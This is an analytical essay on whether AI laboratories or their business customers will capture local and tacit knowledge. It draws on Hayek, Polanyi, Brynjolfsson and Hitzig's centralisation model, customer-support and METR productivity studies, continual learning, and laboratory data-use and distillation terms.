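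### Context, jobs and merging

The same difficulty comes up more generally in the LessWrong discussion, where the commenter who defended Krier says that *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* confuses capability with context. The commenter thinks that giving a powerful model the context for a job, by training or prompting, turns it into a specialised AI.

The author replies that context is a much smaller obstacle for AI than for people, because copies of a model can share what they know quickly and accurately. Jobs also involve little context, mostly who the clients and colleagues are and what they want. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and they spend part of that time learning general professional skills that an AI would already have. The author says that expecting the rest of what they learn to matter a lot is "a big bet against the bitter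 lesson".

But a small piece of context can be worth a lot of money. The author concedes that nobody can usefully summarise a random password, and the insurer's private labour rate is similar. Suppose the insurer has agreed on $62 an hour and its agent assumes $70. On repairs that average ten hours, the insurer overpays by $80 a claim, or $3.2 million a year over 40,000 claims. However, someone can type the correct rate into the system in a few seconds.

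A second objection is that frontier models are best at nearly everything, but not all at once, because each task needs its own context. The author accepts that every machine has to be told which job it is doing. For example, an agent that must choose a high or a low estimate from photographs of a dent can't know which to choose until it is told whether it works for the driver, who wants a high one, or the insurer, who wants a low one. But the author claims that a single machine could hold the experience needed for both jobs and switch between them once told which to do.

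That reply covers instructions and experience. Another commenter raises a third kind of context, private information that other copies of the model lack, such as a company's internal documents. The commenter suspects that it could bring back the many separate agents the author wanted to do without. This seems to me the most serious objection, since better models do not remove the reasons for secrecy.

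Merging what separate copies learn may also be hard. According to one commenter, once continual learning works, copies that each keep adjusting their own weights will drift apart. An agent that has learned to handle hail damage may then be unable to pass that skill to one that has learned about floods, although the insurer could still clone either agent whole. If the copies instead keep their experience as text in enormous context windows, they could send each other the relevant passages, but an agent's notes may make full sense only alongside everything else it has learned. A memory somewhere between weights and plain text could have the same problem. The commenter still expects AIs to share skills much better than people do, and doubts only that the sharing will be instant.

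Others add that a context window eventually fills up, and that a network trained on new material may lose old skills (catastrophic forgetting). The author presumes that whoever solves continual learning will also solve forgetting, and suggests that copies could exchange summaries, or eventually pass on parts of their internal state directly. Another commenter compares this to copying a function from someone else's program, which is useful, but fitting the code into your own program takes work, and it may not be safe.

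Towards the end of the thread, the author and one of the critics nearly identify their real disagreement. The critic expects a single design that can learn any job quickly, but doubts that one model will ever know all the jobs at once, because important new contexts will keep appearing at least as fast as models' capacity to learn them grows. The author doubts that economic life contains that many new contexts, and points out that frontier models came to lead at nearly everything, when five years ago one might have predicted a different AI for every skill. That record is good evidence about skills a model can pick up from public text and practice, but much weaker evidence about work that depends on private information, such as an insurer's files.

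## Whether local knowledge can be moved into a central system

An insurer can keep its files private indefinitely. But local knowledge would be a much weaker reason to expect AI's value to stay local if software could collect what the insurer's adjusters know and a central system could use that knowledge as well as they do. Economists had a similar argument long before AI, about whether a planning board could run a whole economy.

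### Knowledge that is hard to collect

In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central planner with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planner could ever get that information. He granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that it could not have "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling tramp steamers, cargo ships without a fixed route, that would otherwise sail empty or half empty. The shipper has to know which ships are leaving a particular port this week with room in the hold, and that information is useless by the following week.

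Sending local facts to the centre as statistics doesn't help much. Statistics combine things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the world from prices. If a source of tin is lost, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without learning why.

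The shipper could easily tell a planner about the half-empty ship, but there are millions of such facts and they keep changing. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described a different problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others but can't say how they do it. Polanyi's explanation was that they focus on the face as a whole and rely on the nose and eyes without focusing on them, so they can't list these features afterwards. He noted that the police had partly solved this problem by letting witnesses choose matching features from a collection of noses, mouths and other parts of the face.

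Machine learning avoids the problem in a similar way. A conventional programmer has to spell out each step, so people used to have to do any work that nobody could explain. A learning system needs only examples. With enough photographs, it can recognise a particular person without anyone listing that person's features.

This helps more with Polanyi's difficulty than with Hayek's. Old claims files might teach a model an adjuster's feel for hidden damage. But if a body shop lost its best painter on Monday, no archive would contain that fact, even though anyone at the shop could state it. A central system would need someone to report it, or some way to detect that the shop's paintwork had got worse.

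Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare AI models to prices. Both summarise far more knowledge than any one person has, and both lose detail in doing so. Farrell and colleagues expect a model to be most accurate in situations that are common in its training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. They were writing about the models of early 2025. An agent that can look things up relies less on its training data, but the information it needs must still be recorded somewhere it can access.

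### When headquarters should take control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how much of Hayek's conclusion still holds if AI can collect local knowledge and process all of it. They adapt a standard economic theory of ownership. In one of their examples, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, and either each manager owns her café or headquarters owns both.

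Ownership matters because contracts can't cover everything. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but nobody can write a contract that specifies the right amount. She will put in more if she keeps more of the gain, and her share depends partly on what she could earn without headquarters.

The model divides the gain by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when it arrives, taken over every possible order of arrival. The three parties, headquarters and two managers, can arrive in six orders. In three of them, a given manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone, because the two managers can't team up without headquarters. In one order she arrives second, after headquarters, and in two she arrives last. Her incentive therefore puts a weight of 1/2 on what her effort yields alone, 1/6 on what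 it yields with headquarters, and 1/3 on what it yields when all three work together.

Two numbers describe the business. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which the yield of her effort increases when headquarters directs both cafés instead of only hers. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the fraction of the one-café yield she could get without headquarters, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it).

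Suppose a little more effort adds $1 when she and headquarters run her café together.

- If headquarters owns both cafés, the $1 becomes λ dollars, and the weight of 1/6 makes that λ/6. On her own she has no café and produces nothing.
- If she owns her café, she gets 1/6 from working with headquarters and α/2 from what she could do alone.

The three-party part is the same in both cases. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, that is, when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés.

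Proposition 1 is that central ownership produces a larger total gain whenever λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could get half the yield alone, so that α = 0.5, central ownership is sure to produce the larger gain once λ exceeds 2.5. If she could get nothing alone, so that α = 0, any benefit from coordination is enough.

The condition in Proposition 1 is sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation may still be better when λ is below 2.5. With α = 0.5 and λ = 2, for example, the part of the manager's incentive that depends on ownership is about 0.33 under central ownership and 0.42 if she owns the café. She makes less effort under central ownership but headquarters makes more, so the total could be higher or lower.

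In Proposition 2, which draws on Hayek, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a second asset to each café, the knowledge of its neighbourhood, and assume that the café is worthless without it. They also assume that only the manager can hold this knowledge, which makes it inalienable, in economists' terms. The total gain is then larger when the managers own the cafés. Headquarters and one manager get nothing from the other café without the manager who understands it, so λ no longer helps them. Headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés, but a manager who doesn't own hers loses the α/2.

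If AI can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from till receipts, that knowledge can be transferred along with the ovens, and Proposition 1 applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this is happening in several ways. Scanning and language models make written records easier to use, systems learn tacit skills from recordings of people at work, and some models find patterns that no person could. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office may now know better than the shopkeeper because it has detailed sales data.

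Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention that knowledge can move from headquarters to local units. If headquarters' expertise becomes easy to copy, a café manager could use it without giving up control, and decentralisation might become practical where it wasn't before. Advocates of local adaptation hope for roughly this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the centre to keep its advantage wherever local units depend heavily on each other.

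Even if all the knowledge could move, someone at headquarters would have to make sense of it. Proposition 3 covers N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their units. If the managers are alike, centralisation is sure to win when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With α = 0.5, the thresholds are:

| Local units (N) | Units headquarters can process (K) | Centralisation is sure to win when λ exceeds |
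|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 5 | 30.2 |

With ten managers, halving K, the amount headquarters can process, doubles the threshold. With a hundred managers and K still at five, coordination would have to multiply the value of effort thirtyfold to reach the threshold. AI favours the centre in a second way here, because a model that can read thousands of pages at once, and search for the rest, raises K.

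However, the model compares only two extremes. In it, if a headquarters owns ten cafés but can process only five, neither it nor the managers of the other five get any coordination gain from those cafés. A real chain could leave those five alone. The model also uses the same multiplier for every combination of cafés, which the paper admits is a strong assumption, and the paper doesn't estimate λ or α for any actual business. The model is good evidence about the direction of the effect of cheaper knowledge and processing, but its size depends on numbers that nobody in this argument has supplied.

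### From headquarters to an AI supplier

The model is about control within a firm or a franchise. Applying it to the dispute over frontier models would mean treating an AI laboratory as the headquarters and its customers as the managers, which requires several more assumptions.

Suppose the managers are ten rival insurers. Each can already settle most claims alone, so α might be 0.9. Even if the laboratory could process everything, λ would have to exceed 2.1 for centralisation to be sure to win. But λ is probably not far above 1, because a dent in a car covered by one insurer has very little to do with a dent in a car covered by another. Fraud is an exception, since insurers can only detect that a body shop has billed two of them for the same bumper if someone compares their files.

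The parties in the model also choose their ownership arrangement together and share the gain. Rival insurers would be reluctant to do that, and competition law might stop them.

An AI laboratory can sell a model to an insurer's claims department without controlling the department. The forces Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe are more likely to shift decisions from the insurer's adjusters to its own head office than to the laboratory. The head office might use a frontier model or an open-weight one to make those decisions. This would centralise decisions within the firm, but from the laboratory's point of view the insurer would still be adapting a general model to its own business.

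### Cookies and supermarkets

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's historical cases fit this reading. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built an expert system, software that applies rules written in advance, to run its shops from headquarters. It forecast how many customers would come and told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, which varieties to push, and whether to call in extra staff. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, told a magazine in 1987, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

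Walmart went further, and beginning in 1987 it linked every store to its headquarters through what was then the country's largest private satellite network, so that managers there could see sales of each product as they happened. In 1991 it added Retail Link, which generated restocking orders for each store and shared live data with suppliers. Central managers, rather than store managers, decided what each store would stock and how much of it.

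Both firms moved decisions to the centre with technology far weaker than today's AI. Their software needed only enough of a good shop manager's knowledge to make the decisions that mattered to sales, and a till records a good part of what a neighbourhood likes to eat. A central system can apparently do better than local managers without the knowledge that Hayek and Polanyi thought it would lack, if coordination is worth more than whatever the system misses. But the accounts of these firms come from magazine articles, books and business-school cases, with no comparison group, so they can't show how much better the shops did than they would have under their own managers.

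The wider figures fit the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger. However, chains have other advantages, such as buying in bulk, and a larger firm doesn't necessarily give its local managers less freedom.

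Retailers did the centralising themselves. Walmart, not the companies that sold it computers and satellite links, ended up deciding what went on the shelves. An AI supplier might have a better chance of taking that role, because its product can make decisions itself.

### Copying the best workers

The clearest evidence that software can collect tacit knowledge comes from a customer-support centre. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American company that sold business software to small firms. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of which the agent spent working out what was wrong.

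An outside AI company built an assistant on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and fine-tuned it on past chats labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. The best agents know when to ask another question before offering a solution, or how to calm an angry customer, and much of this is hard to write into a manual. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents from the agents' employer. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

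The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because it had a limited budget and only two trainers to teach everyone. Agents on the same team therefore got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's results changed after getting access with changes among agents who didn't yet have it, adjusting for the month and the agent's experience. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 0.30, a 15% gain on the average of 1.97. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

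Less skilled and less experienced agents gained much more, about 30%. Agents with two months in the job who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't use it. The most experienced and skilled agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones, as one would expect if the tool was passing on the best agents' habits.

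Managers decided who got access first, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, but the researchers had no record of which workers had been in its control group, so they had to compare the treated workers with everyone else. The findings also come from one firm, which used a model that is now several generations old.

When the assistant went down unexpectedly, agents who had used it still did better than they had before they got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. They had learned some of the best workers' skills through the system. In this centre, software gathered knowledge centrally, but individual agents still made the decisions. This is closer to the case in which headquarters' expertise spreads outwards than to Mrs. Fields.

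Still, an outside supplier did the gathering. A claims vendor or a laboratory could gather adjusters' corrections the same way if the insurer let it. Contracts would determine who may keep the result.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and properly randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Alibaba's human agents handle refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by chat, often in several chats at once. Randomly chosen agents got an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. It combined Alibaba's own Qwen models with software tuned to customer support. On average, the assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

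Weaker agents again gained the most. Agents whose earlier ratings put them in the top fifth did worse with the assistant. Customers rated them lower and came back more often. Records show that when top agents used the assistant, they spent more time away from the chat and took longer to reply, so it may have disrupted a routine that worked. Their worse results don't necessarily mean that they had knowledge the assistant couldn't copy.

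In both companies the central system was a good substitute for experience that an agent didn't have yet, but neither study shows that it could replace the best agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even top agents followed its suggestions more over time, although this made their chats slightly worse. If the system can't replace these agents, this is a problem for the firm, because later versions will have less to learn from if the agents stop trying new things.

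### Developers in code they knew

The support assistant had learned from the firm's own chats. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of AI tools without that kind of preparation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested them with 16 programmers who knew their work extremely well. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

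The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, that averaged two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were near the frontier at the time.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Outside economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

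Part of the explanation may be the kind of knowledge Polanyi described. Developers told Becker and colleagues that the AI behaved like a newcomer to the project and made changes in the wrong places. One explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, and that this was very hard to convey to the model. AI slowed developers down more on tasks they already knew well, but helped with things they hadn't done before. One developer said it had saved him three hours on a tool he was using for the first time.

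This evidence is only suggestive, because the trial was too small to separate the effects of the possible causes. The researchers looked at about 20 and found some support for five: undocumented knowledge, overconfidence in AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and unreliable output. Unreliable output would have wasted the developers' time even if the model had been given complete information about the project.

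The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither interval rules out that AI had no effect on task time.

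By then many developers were unwilling to work without AI, which undermined the experiment. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take AI two hours and him twenty, in case he was randomly assigned to do it without AI. Since the missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most, METR thinks its estimates are too low. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the new data suggest a material speedup from newer models but are only very weak evidence of the size of the change. An outside reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated the speedup at 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot. Because it used the same data, it also lacks the tasks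 that developers held back.

Survey estimates are much larger. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI had multiplied their speed by 3 and the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

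So AI probably went from slowing these experts down to speeding them up within about a year. The later results don't show why. The newer agents may have found more of a project's unwritten rules on their own, or they may have become good enough at programming that the missing rules mattered less. Such rules are also easy to look for in software, because a project usually keeps its code and a history of changes, while most body shops keep no comparable record of how they repair a bumper. An agent that reads ten years of a project's changes might discover why an odd line of code is there.

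### What might stay out of reach

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decisions might stay local even with very capable AI. The most relevant here concerns rare cases. A system that learns from records does best on common situations, and there may be thousands of unusual ones with hardly any data on each. People can often learn from one or two examples. They may also notice things that no one records, such as a tremor in a customer's voice.

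The customer-support study offers some evidence for this. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which individual agents seldom saw but which came up often enough across the whole centre for it to learn them. When it had too little training data on a topic, it made no suggestion. Pooling cases therefore makes more problems frequent enough to learn. An insurer with 40,000 claims a year has seen many things that no single adjuster has, and a vendor serving fifty insurers would have seen more still. Some cases will still be new to everyone, but in those the adjuster on the spot has no relevant experience either, only a closer look at the car.

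Distance is another reason to run an AI system near where it is used, though the system could still be a copy of a laboratory's general model. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive, and trading firms put their computers next to the exchange to save fractions of a second. The delay hardly matters for car insurance, where a claim takes days.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that even AI agents can't write contracts that cover every contingency, so separate agents may need authority to act when something unforeseen happens. They answer this objection partly by citing studies in which one strong agent did better than several working together.

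Law and preference can limit centralisation regardless of what AI can do. Privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, competition authorities can block mergers, and a licensing board can insist on a human doctor or pilot. People may also want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though they accept that local decisions may work better during a turbulent transition. Their prediction is reasonable for rare cases and processing limits, but much less secure for law and preference, because voters who dislike centralisation could make those exceptions grow.

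Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine think local knowledge will be much harder to centralise. In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (2025), they point out that even a superintelligent company might not know that people on one street keep telling each other they want a coffee shop. To learn everything like this, it would need "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person", and possibly a probe in every brain. Drago and Laine expect the public to resist, as people have often resisted governments that tried to watch and plan their lives, because people understand that they would be giving up power. They also say that language models tend towards a bland average of what is online and miss any one person's view. They have a stake in this argument because they were planning to tune models to individuals' knowledge.

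Their argument is strongest against the most extreme form of centralisation, a single system that allocates everything in society. Few businesses need anything like that. The support centre already recorded every chat, and Walmart already recorded sales at its tills. An insurer that wants its agents' know-how can start with the claims files. Where people already work on computers, much of the surveillance has happened, and employees may have had little say in it.

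Employees can also resist more quietly by keeping useful discoveries to themselves, which a camera won't reveal. Other knowledge doesn't exist as data until somebody acts on it, as Drago and Laine's coffee shop shows. The neighbours might not answer a survey and might not know what they would pay, but opening a shop is one way to find out.

Local knowledge also has to be renewed, so collecting it once is much less valuable than it sounds. Suppose the insurer captures everything its adjusters know about 200 body shops and then lets a central system set every price. The adjusters no longer have much reason to visit the shops or maintain relationships with the people who work there. Two years later, some shops have changed hands, but the system still prices their repairs based on the previous owners' habits. To keep up, the insurer must either pay people to keep learning about shops whose prices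 they no longer set, or use AI agents that deal with the shops every day and learn from the experience.

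## Who keeps what a deployed system learns

Suppose the insurer chooses the agents, and one of them handles repairs at the same body shop every day. Within a few months, it learns that the shop always reports a second fault after removing a bumper. Where the agent stores that knowledge largely determines who can use it later.

The simplest place to keep what a system learns is the context window. The insurer's software puts the shop's old bills into the prompt, and the model detects the pattern while pricing the new claim. The model's weights don't change, so it doesn't retain the pattern after the claim closes. But the insurer still has the bills and can use them with another copy of the model or with a rival lab's model. To combine what two copies found, the insurer can give one copy both sets of documents, as long as they fit in the window.

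An agent can also keep written memory. It saves a note, such as "ring road shop: check the bracket before approving", and reads it before the next claim. A person can correct the note, and a different model can use it. Whoever runs the storage holds the notes, so an insurer that uses a vendor's built-in memory feature may have trouble moving them elsewhere. Two agents can pool their notes by copying files, but the notes may conflict if, for example, one agent has written that the shop pads its bills and the other that it is honest.

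Fine-tuning on traces, as Unilever did with its trade claims, stores what the system learned in the model's weights. If the insurer tunes an open-weight model on its own machines, it can keep the resulting file. If it tunes a laboratory's closed model, the laboratory normally runs the tuned model, and the insurer can use it only while it remains a customer.

Renting a training service is somewhere in between. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, uploaded datasets count as the customer's content, but the company can withdraw the base models it offers at any time. The insurer should therefore keep its traces so that it can tune a different model if needed. Traces also make it easier to combine two tuned models. Averaging the models' weights sometimes preserves both skills and sometimes damages them, but anyone with both sets of traces can train one model on all of them.

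With continual learning, an agent's weights would change as it worked, without a separate training project. Whoever hosted the weights would hold what the agent learned. This is also the hardest kind of learning to merge, because the weights of different copies of the model would diverge.

### Six months on the job

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive when an AI system would be able to learn on the job what a video editor knows after six months. Patel's video editors spend months learning what his audience likes, what he likes, and how to trade one off against the other.

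Amodei's answer was mostly about access. A sufficiently capable system would control a computer, watch the earlier interviews, read what people wrote about them online, study the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He thought unreliable computer use was one obstacle to this. He recalled that models' scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in fifteen months.

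Patel replied that he had the same trouble with tasks that needed no computer skills. When he asked models to pick the best clips from a transcript, they did "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he could not help them improve over time the way he could help an employee.

Amodei then said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it hasn't spent a year at the company. A new programmer might need six months to understand a large codebase, but the model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, and he doubted that many other jobs have one. Amodei thought this supported his point, because the model had still learned from its context what a person would have learned on the job.

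They could both be right. Reading can replace months of experience where that experience was recorded. Patel's old edits show which passages he cut but not why, and he may not be able to explain.

The record may also be too large to fit in a model's context. Amodei said a context of a million tokens can hold days of human learning. If the insurer's claims files average 5,000 tokens each, a year's 40,000 claims come to 200 million tokens, enough to fill 200 such windows. The claims from one of its 200 body shops would just fill one. At $2 per million tokens, reading a full window for every claim would cost $80,000 a year, whereas reading a 500-token note with the main lessons would cost $40. Storing and reusing the model's working state would reduce the larger bill. The note, however, contains only what the agent selected as important when it wrote it.

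Amodei compared learning from context to human learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought that this and what models learn in training might together be enough for AI companies to earn trillions of dollars. Continual learning was still unsolved, and he saw a good chance that Anthropic would solve it within a year or two.

Amodei mentioned longer contexts as one approach. Patel pointed out that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but much more slowly after that, and that users report worse results when a window is very full. Amodei called this an engineering problem. A model may do badly with long contexts if it was trained only on short ones, and the provider also has to keep a large working memory on its chips for each conversation.

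The editor gave even odds that within one to two years, or perhaps three, AI would match a person with six months' experience, and said he was at least 95% sure that it would within ten. Anthropic charges by the token, so it earns more when customers feed whole archives into a model.

Continual learning would also change what happens to a correction. In *Closed Source AI Models are not Trojan Horses*, a commentary written after Nadella's July 2026 essay on the subject, Friedman says that a correction can change a general model today only if the provider logs it, keeps it, selects it for training, and includes it in a later version. A contract can forbid any of these steps.

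### Arrow's paradox in reverse

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out a difficulty in selling information. Suppose a retired adjuster offers to sell the insurer a trick for spotting padded bills. The insurer can't tell what the trick is worth until the adjuster explains it, and by then the insurer has no need to pay. Arrow saw patents as a partial remedy, because they let inventors disclose an idea without giving it away.

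On 12 July 2026 Nadella published an essay on X called "The Reverse Information Paradox", which PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026) quotes at length. In his version, the buyer gives information away. He argues that a firm pays for AI with money and "again with something even more valuable", the knowledge it has to reveal to get good answers. He calls what escapes "exhaust", meaning the prompts people write, the tools agents use, and above all the corrections people make. When an adjuster changes the agent's estimate from $900 to $1,350 and explains that this shop never replaces the bracket the first time, she records knowledge that no manual contained.

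Nadella thinks the imbalance grows because the seller keeps learning about the customer, who finds out little of what the seller has learned. He wants each firm to keep its traces, private tests, memory and tuned weights inside a boundary that nothing crosses without the firm's consent.

Removing names from a customer's data would do little to stop an AI supplier from learning from it. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, imagines a manufacturer that gives a supplier twenty years of equipment-failure records. The supplier deletes every name and serial number, but its system can still learn which failures matter and which repairs worked. Brown, a technology lawyer, treats this as a question of confidentiality and trade secrets as well as privacy. *Black Box Absorption* (2025) makes a similar argument about people's original ideas, which platforms can pass through internal systems for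 annotation and retraining.

*Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Microsoft sells the kind of protected environment Nadella recommends. Alex Karp, who runs the data-software company Palantir, has made the same complaint, which also suits his business. Nadella doesn't estimate how much value enterprises give away. One correction is worth very little to a laboratory, so the danger depends on whether the laboratory is allowed to collect thousands of them and train on them.

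### What the laboratories may do with the data

Nadella writes that laboratories "reserve the right to learn from customer usage and interaction data". Standard contracts for business customers mostly rule this out. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement allows the company to use what a business customer types and receives only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI needs the customer's explicit agreement to use that content to develop or improve its services. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, which the tracking site ConductAtlas copied in May 2026, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Friedman found comparable promises from Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon.

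The main exception is feedback from customers, which OpenAI can use without restriction or payment. According to Friedman, when someone at a business clicks thumbs-down in Anthropic's product, the report can include the whole conversation, and Anthropic may train on it unless the business's administrators have turned the feature off. The promise not to train covers a correction that an adjuster gives the agent in the chat, but if she clicks thumbs-down and makes the same correction in the feedback report, the AI company may be able to use it.

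*Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) looks for gaps in the wording of a laboratory's promise not to "train models" on customers' content. The laboratory might still use that content to write benchmarks, tune its own prompts, or improve routing. It might also produce summaries that customers never see and claim that these are not customer content. Anthropic has published a method for sorting conversations into anonymous categories of use, which could show it where the demand is. Customers can hardly check any of this, because only the laboratory knows what went into its models.

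They also warn that laboratories can change their terms, particularly if customers come to depend on them. OpenAI's agreement gives some protection against this. Changes generally don't affect an order that both sides have already signed, so an insurer could keep its old terms until it started using a service launched later, when the new terms would apply.

Dinneen and Vagle report that firms whose contracts prevent Anthropic from storing any of their data could not use Fable 5, then its leading model. Anthropic said it needed to keep the data for safety work and would not train on it. This is much less than taking customers' know-how, but it shows that firms will accept new data terms to get a model they want.

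If a laboratory misused the data, the law might not help much. To win a trade-secret case, the insurer would have to identify a specific secret, but most of the value may be spread over millions of words of prompts and corrections. Judges would probably hesitate to order a company to delete an entire model. American antitrust law does little to stop a powerful seller from demanding data from its customers. If the laboratory later started selling claims software, a court would probably see that as welcome competition. European law is stricter. After EU regulators accused Amazon of using its marketplace sellers' private data to compete with them, Amazon promised to stop. Dinneen and Vagle still expect European enforcement to be too slow.

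The insurer's other software suppliers may pose a greater risk. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) reports that standard clauses in business software agreements give vendors broad rights to train on source code, financial records and customer data. In July 2026, however, HubSpot, which sells marketing software, withdrew new terms within four days of publishing them after customers questioned its AI training and data-sharing settings, according to PPC Land.

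Consumers get weaker protection. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets users of its free and personal paid plans choose whether the company may train on their chats and coding sessions. If they agree, Anthropic can keep new and resumed conversations for five years instead of 30 days. An insurance adjuster who pastes a claim into her personal account may therefore let Anthropic train on the insurer's data without realising it.

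### Training on a model's answers

Nadella's complaint about distillation is better supported. He supports training on public data under fair use, but finds it ironic that laboratories do this and then restrict what customers may do with the answers. Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, bar customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing AI models. Its *K12 Terms* for schools use the same wording. Vincent compared several laboratories' terms in *Live by the free content for training* and concluded that collecting answers in bulk to train a new model violates them.

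OpenAI's version is narrower. Customers own the answers but may not use them to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. They may use them to tune OpenAI's own models, and to build models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. The insurer could therefore ask OpenAI's model to label old claims as simple or complicated, and train a small in-house router on the labels.

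It is less clear whether the insurer is allowed to train an open-weight model to write whole settlements by imitating OpenAI's answers. If OpenAI sells nothing similar, the insurer can argue that its model doesn't compete. That argument would weaken if OpenAI launched a claims product, and it may already be weak, because the model replaces work the insurer would otherwise buy from OpenAI. As laboratories sell more kinds of product, the same clause covers more of what their customers might want to train.

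The restriction also affects traces, because a trace mixes the model's answers with the adjuster's corrections. The insurer can avoid the problem by training only on photographs, final bills and what its own people wrote, but then it loses the record of how the agent reached each answer. Nadella wants firms to have the right to train on all of it. Large customers can negotiate for that right, and Friedman recommends that they do.

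Overall, Friedman considers dependency a bigger danger than theft. A firm may own all its documents and answers and still be unable to move its work to another supplier, because its prompts, tools and checks fit one model. He advises firms to keep their tests, memory and records outside the model provider's system, at least for important work. But he adds that Nadella's boundary could leave a firm just as dependent on Microsoft's cloud.

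### Google's lead in search

If a laboratory could learn from all its customers at once, it might build a lead that nobody could close. Google did this in search. Each search helped it improve its results, better results attracted more searches, and Microsoft fell behind. Garicano and Saa-Requejo regard this as the favourable case for the laboratories, but doubt it carries over to AI. The data that would improve a deployed model is on the customers' servers, and contracts usually bar the laboratories from training on it. By 2008 Google also had far more search data than Microsoft, but Garicano and Saa-Requejo see a much smaller gap between the frontier laboratories and open-weight models.

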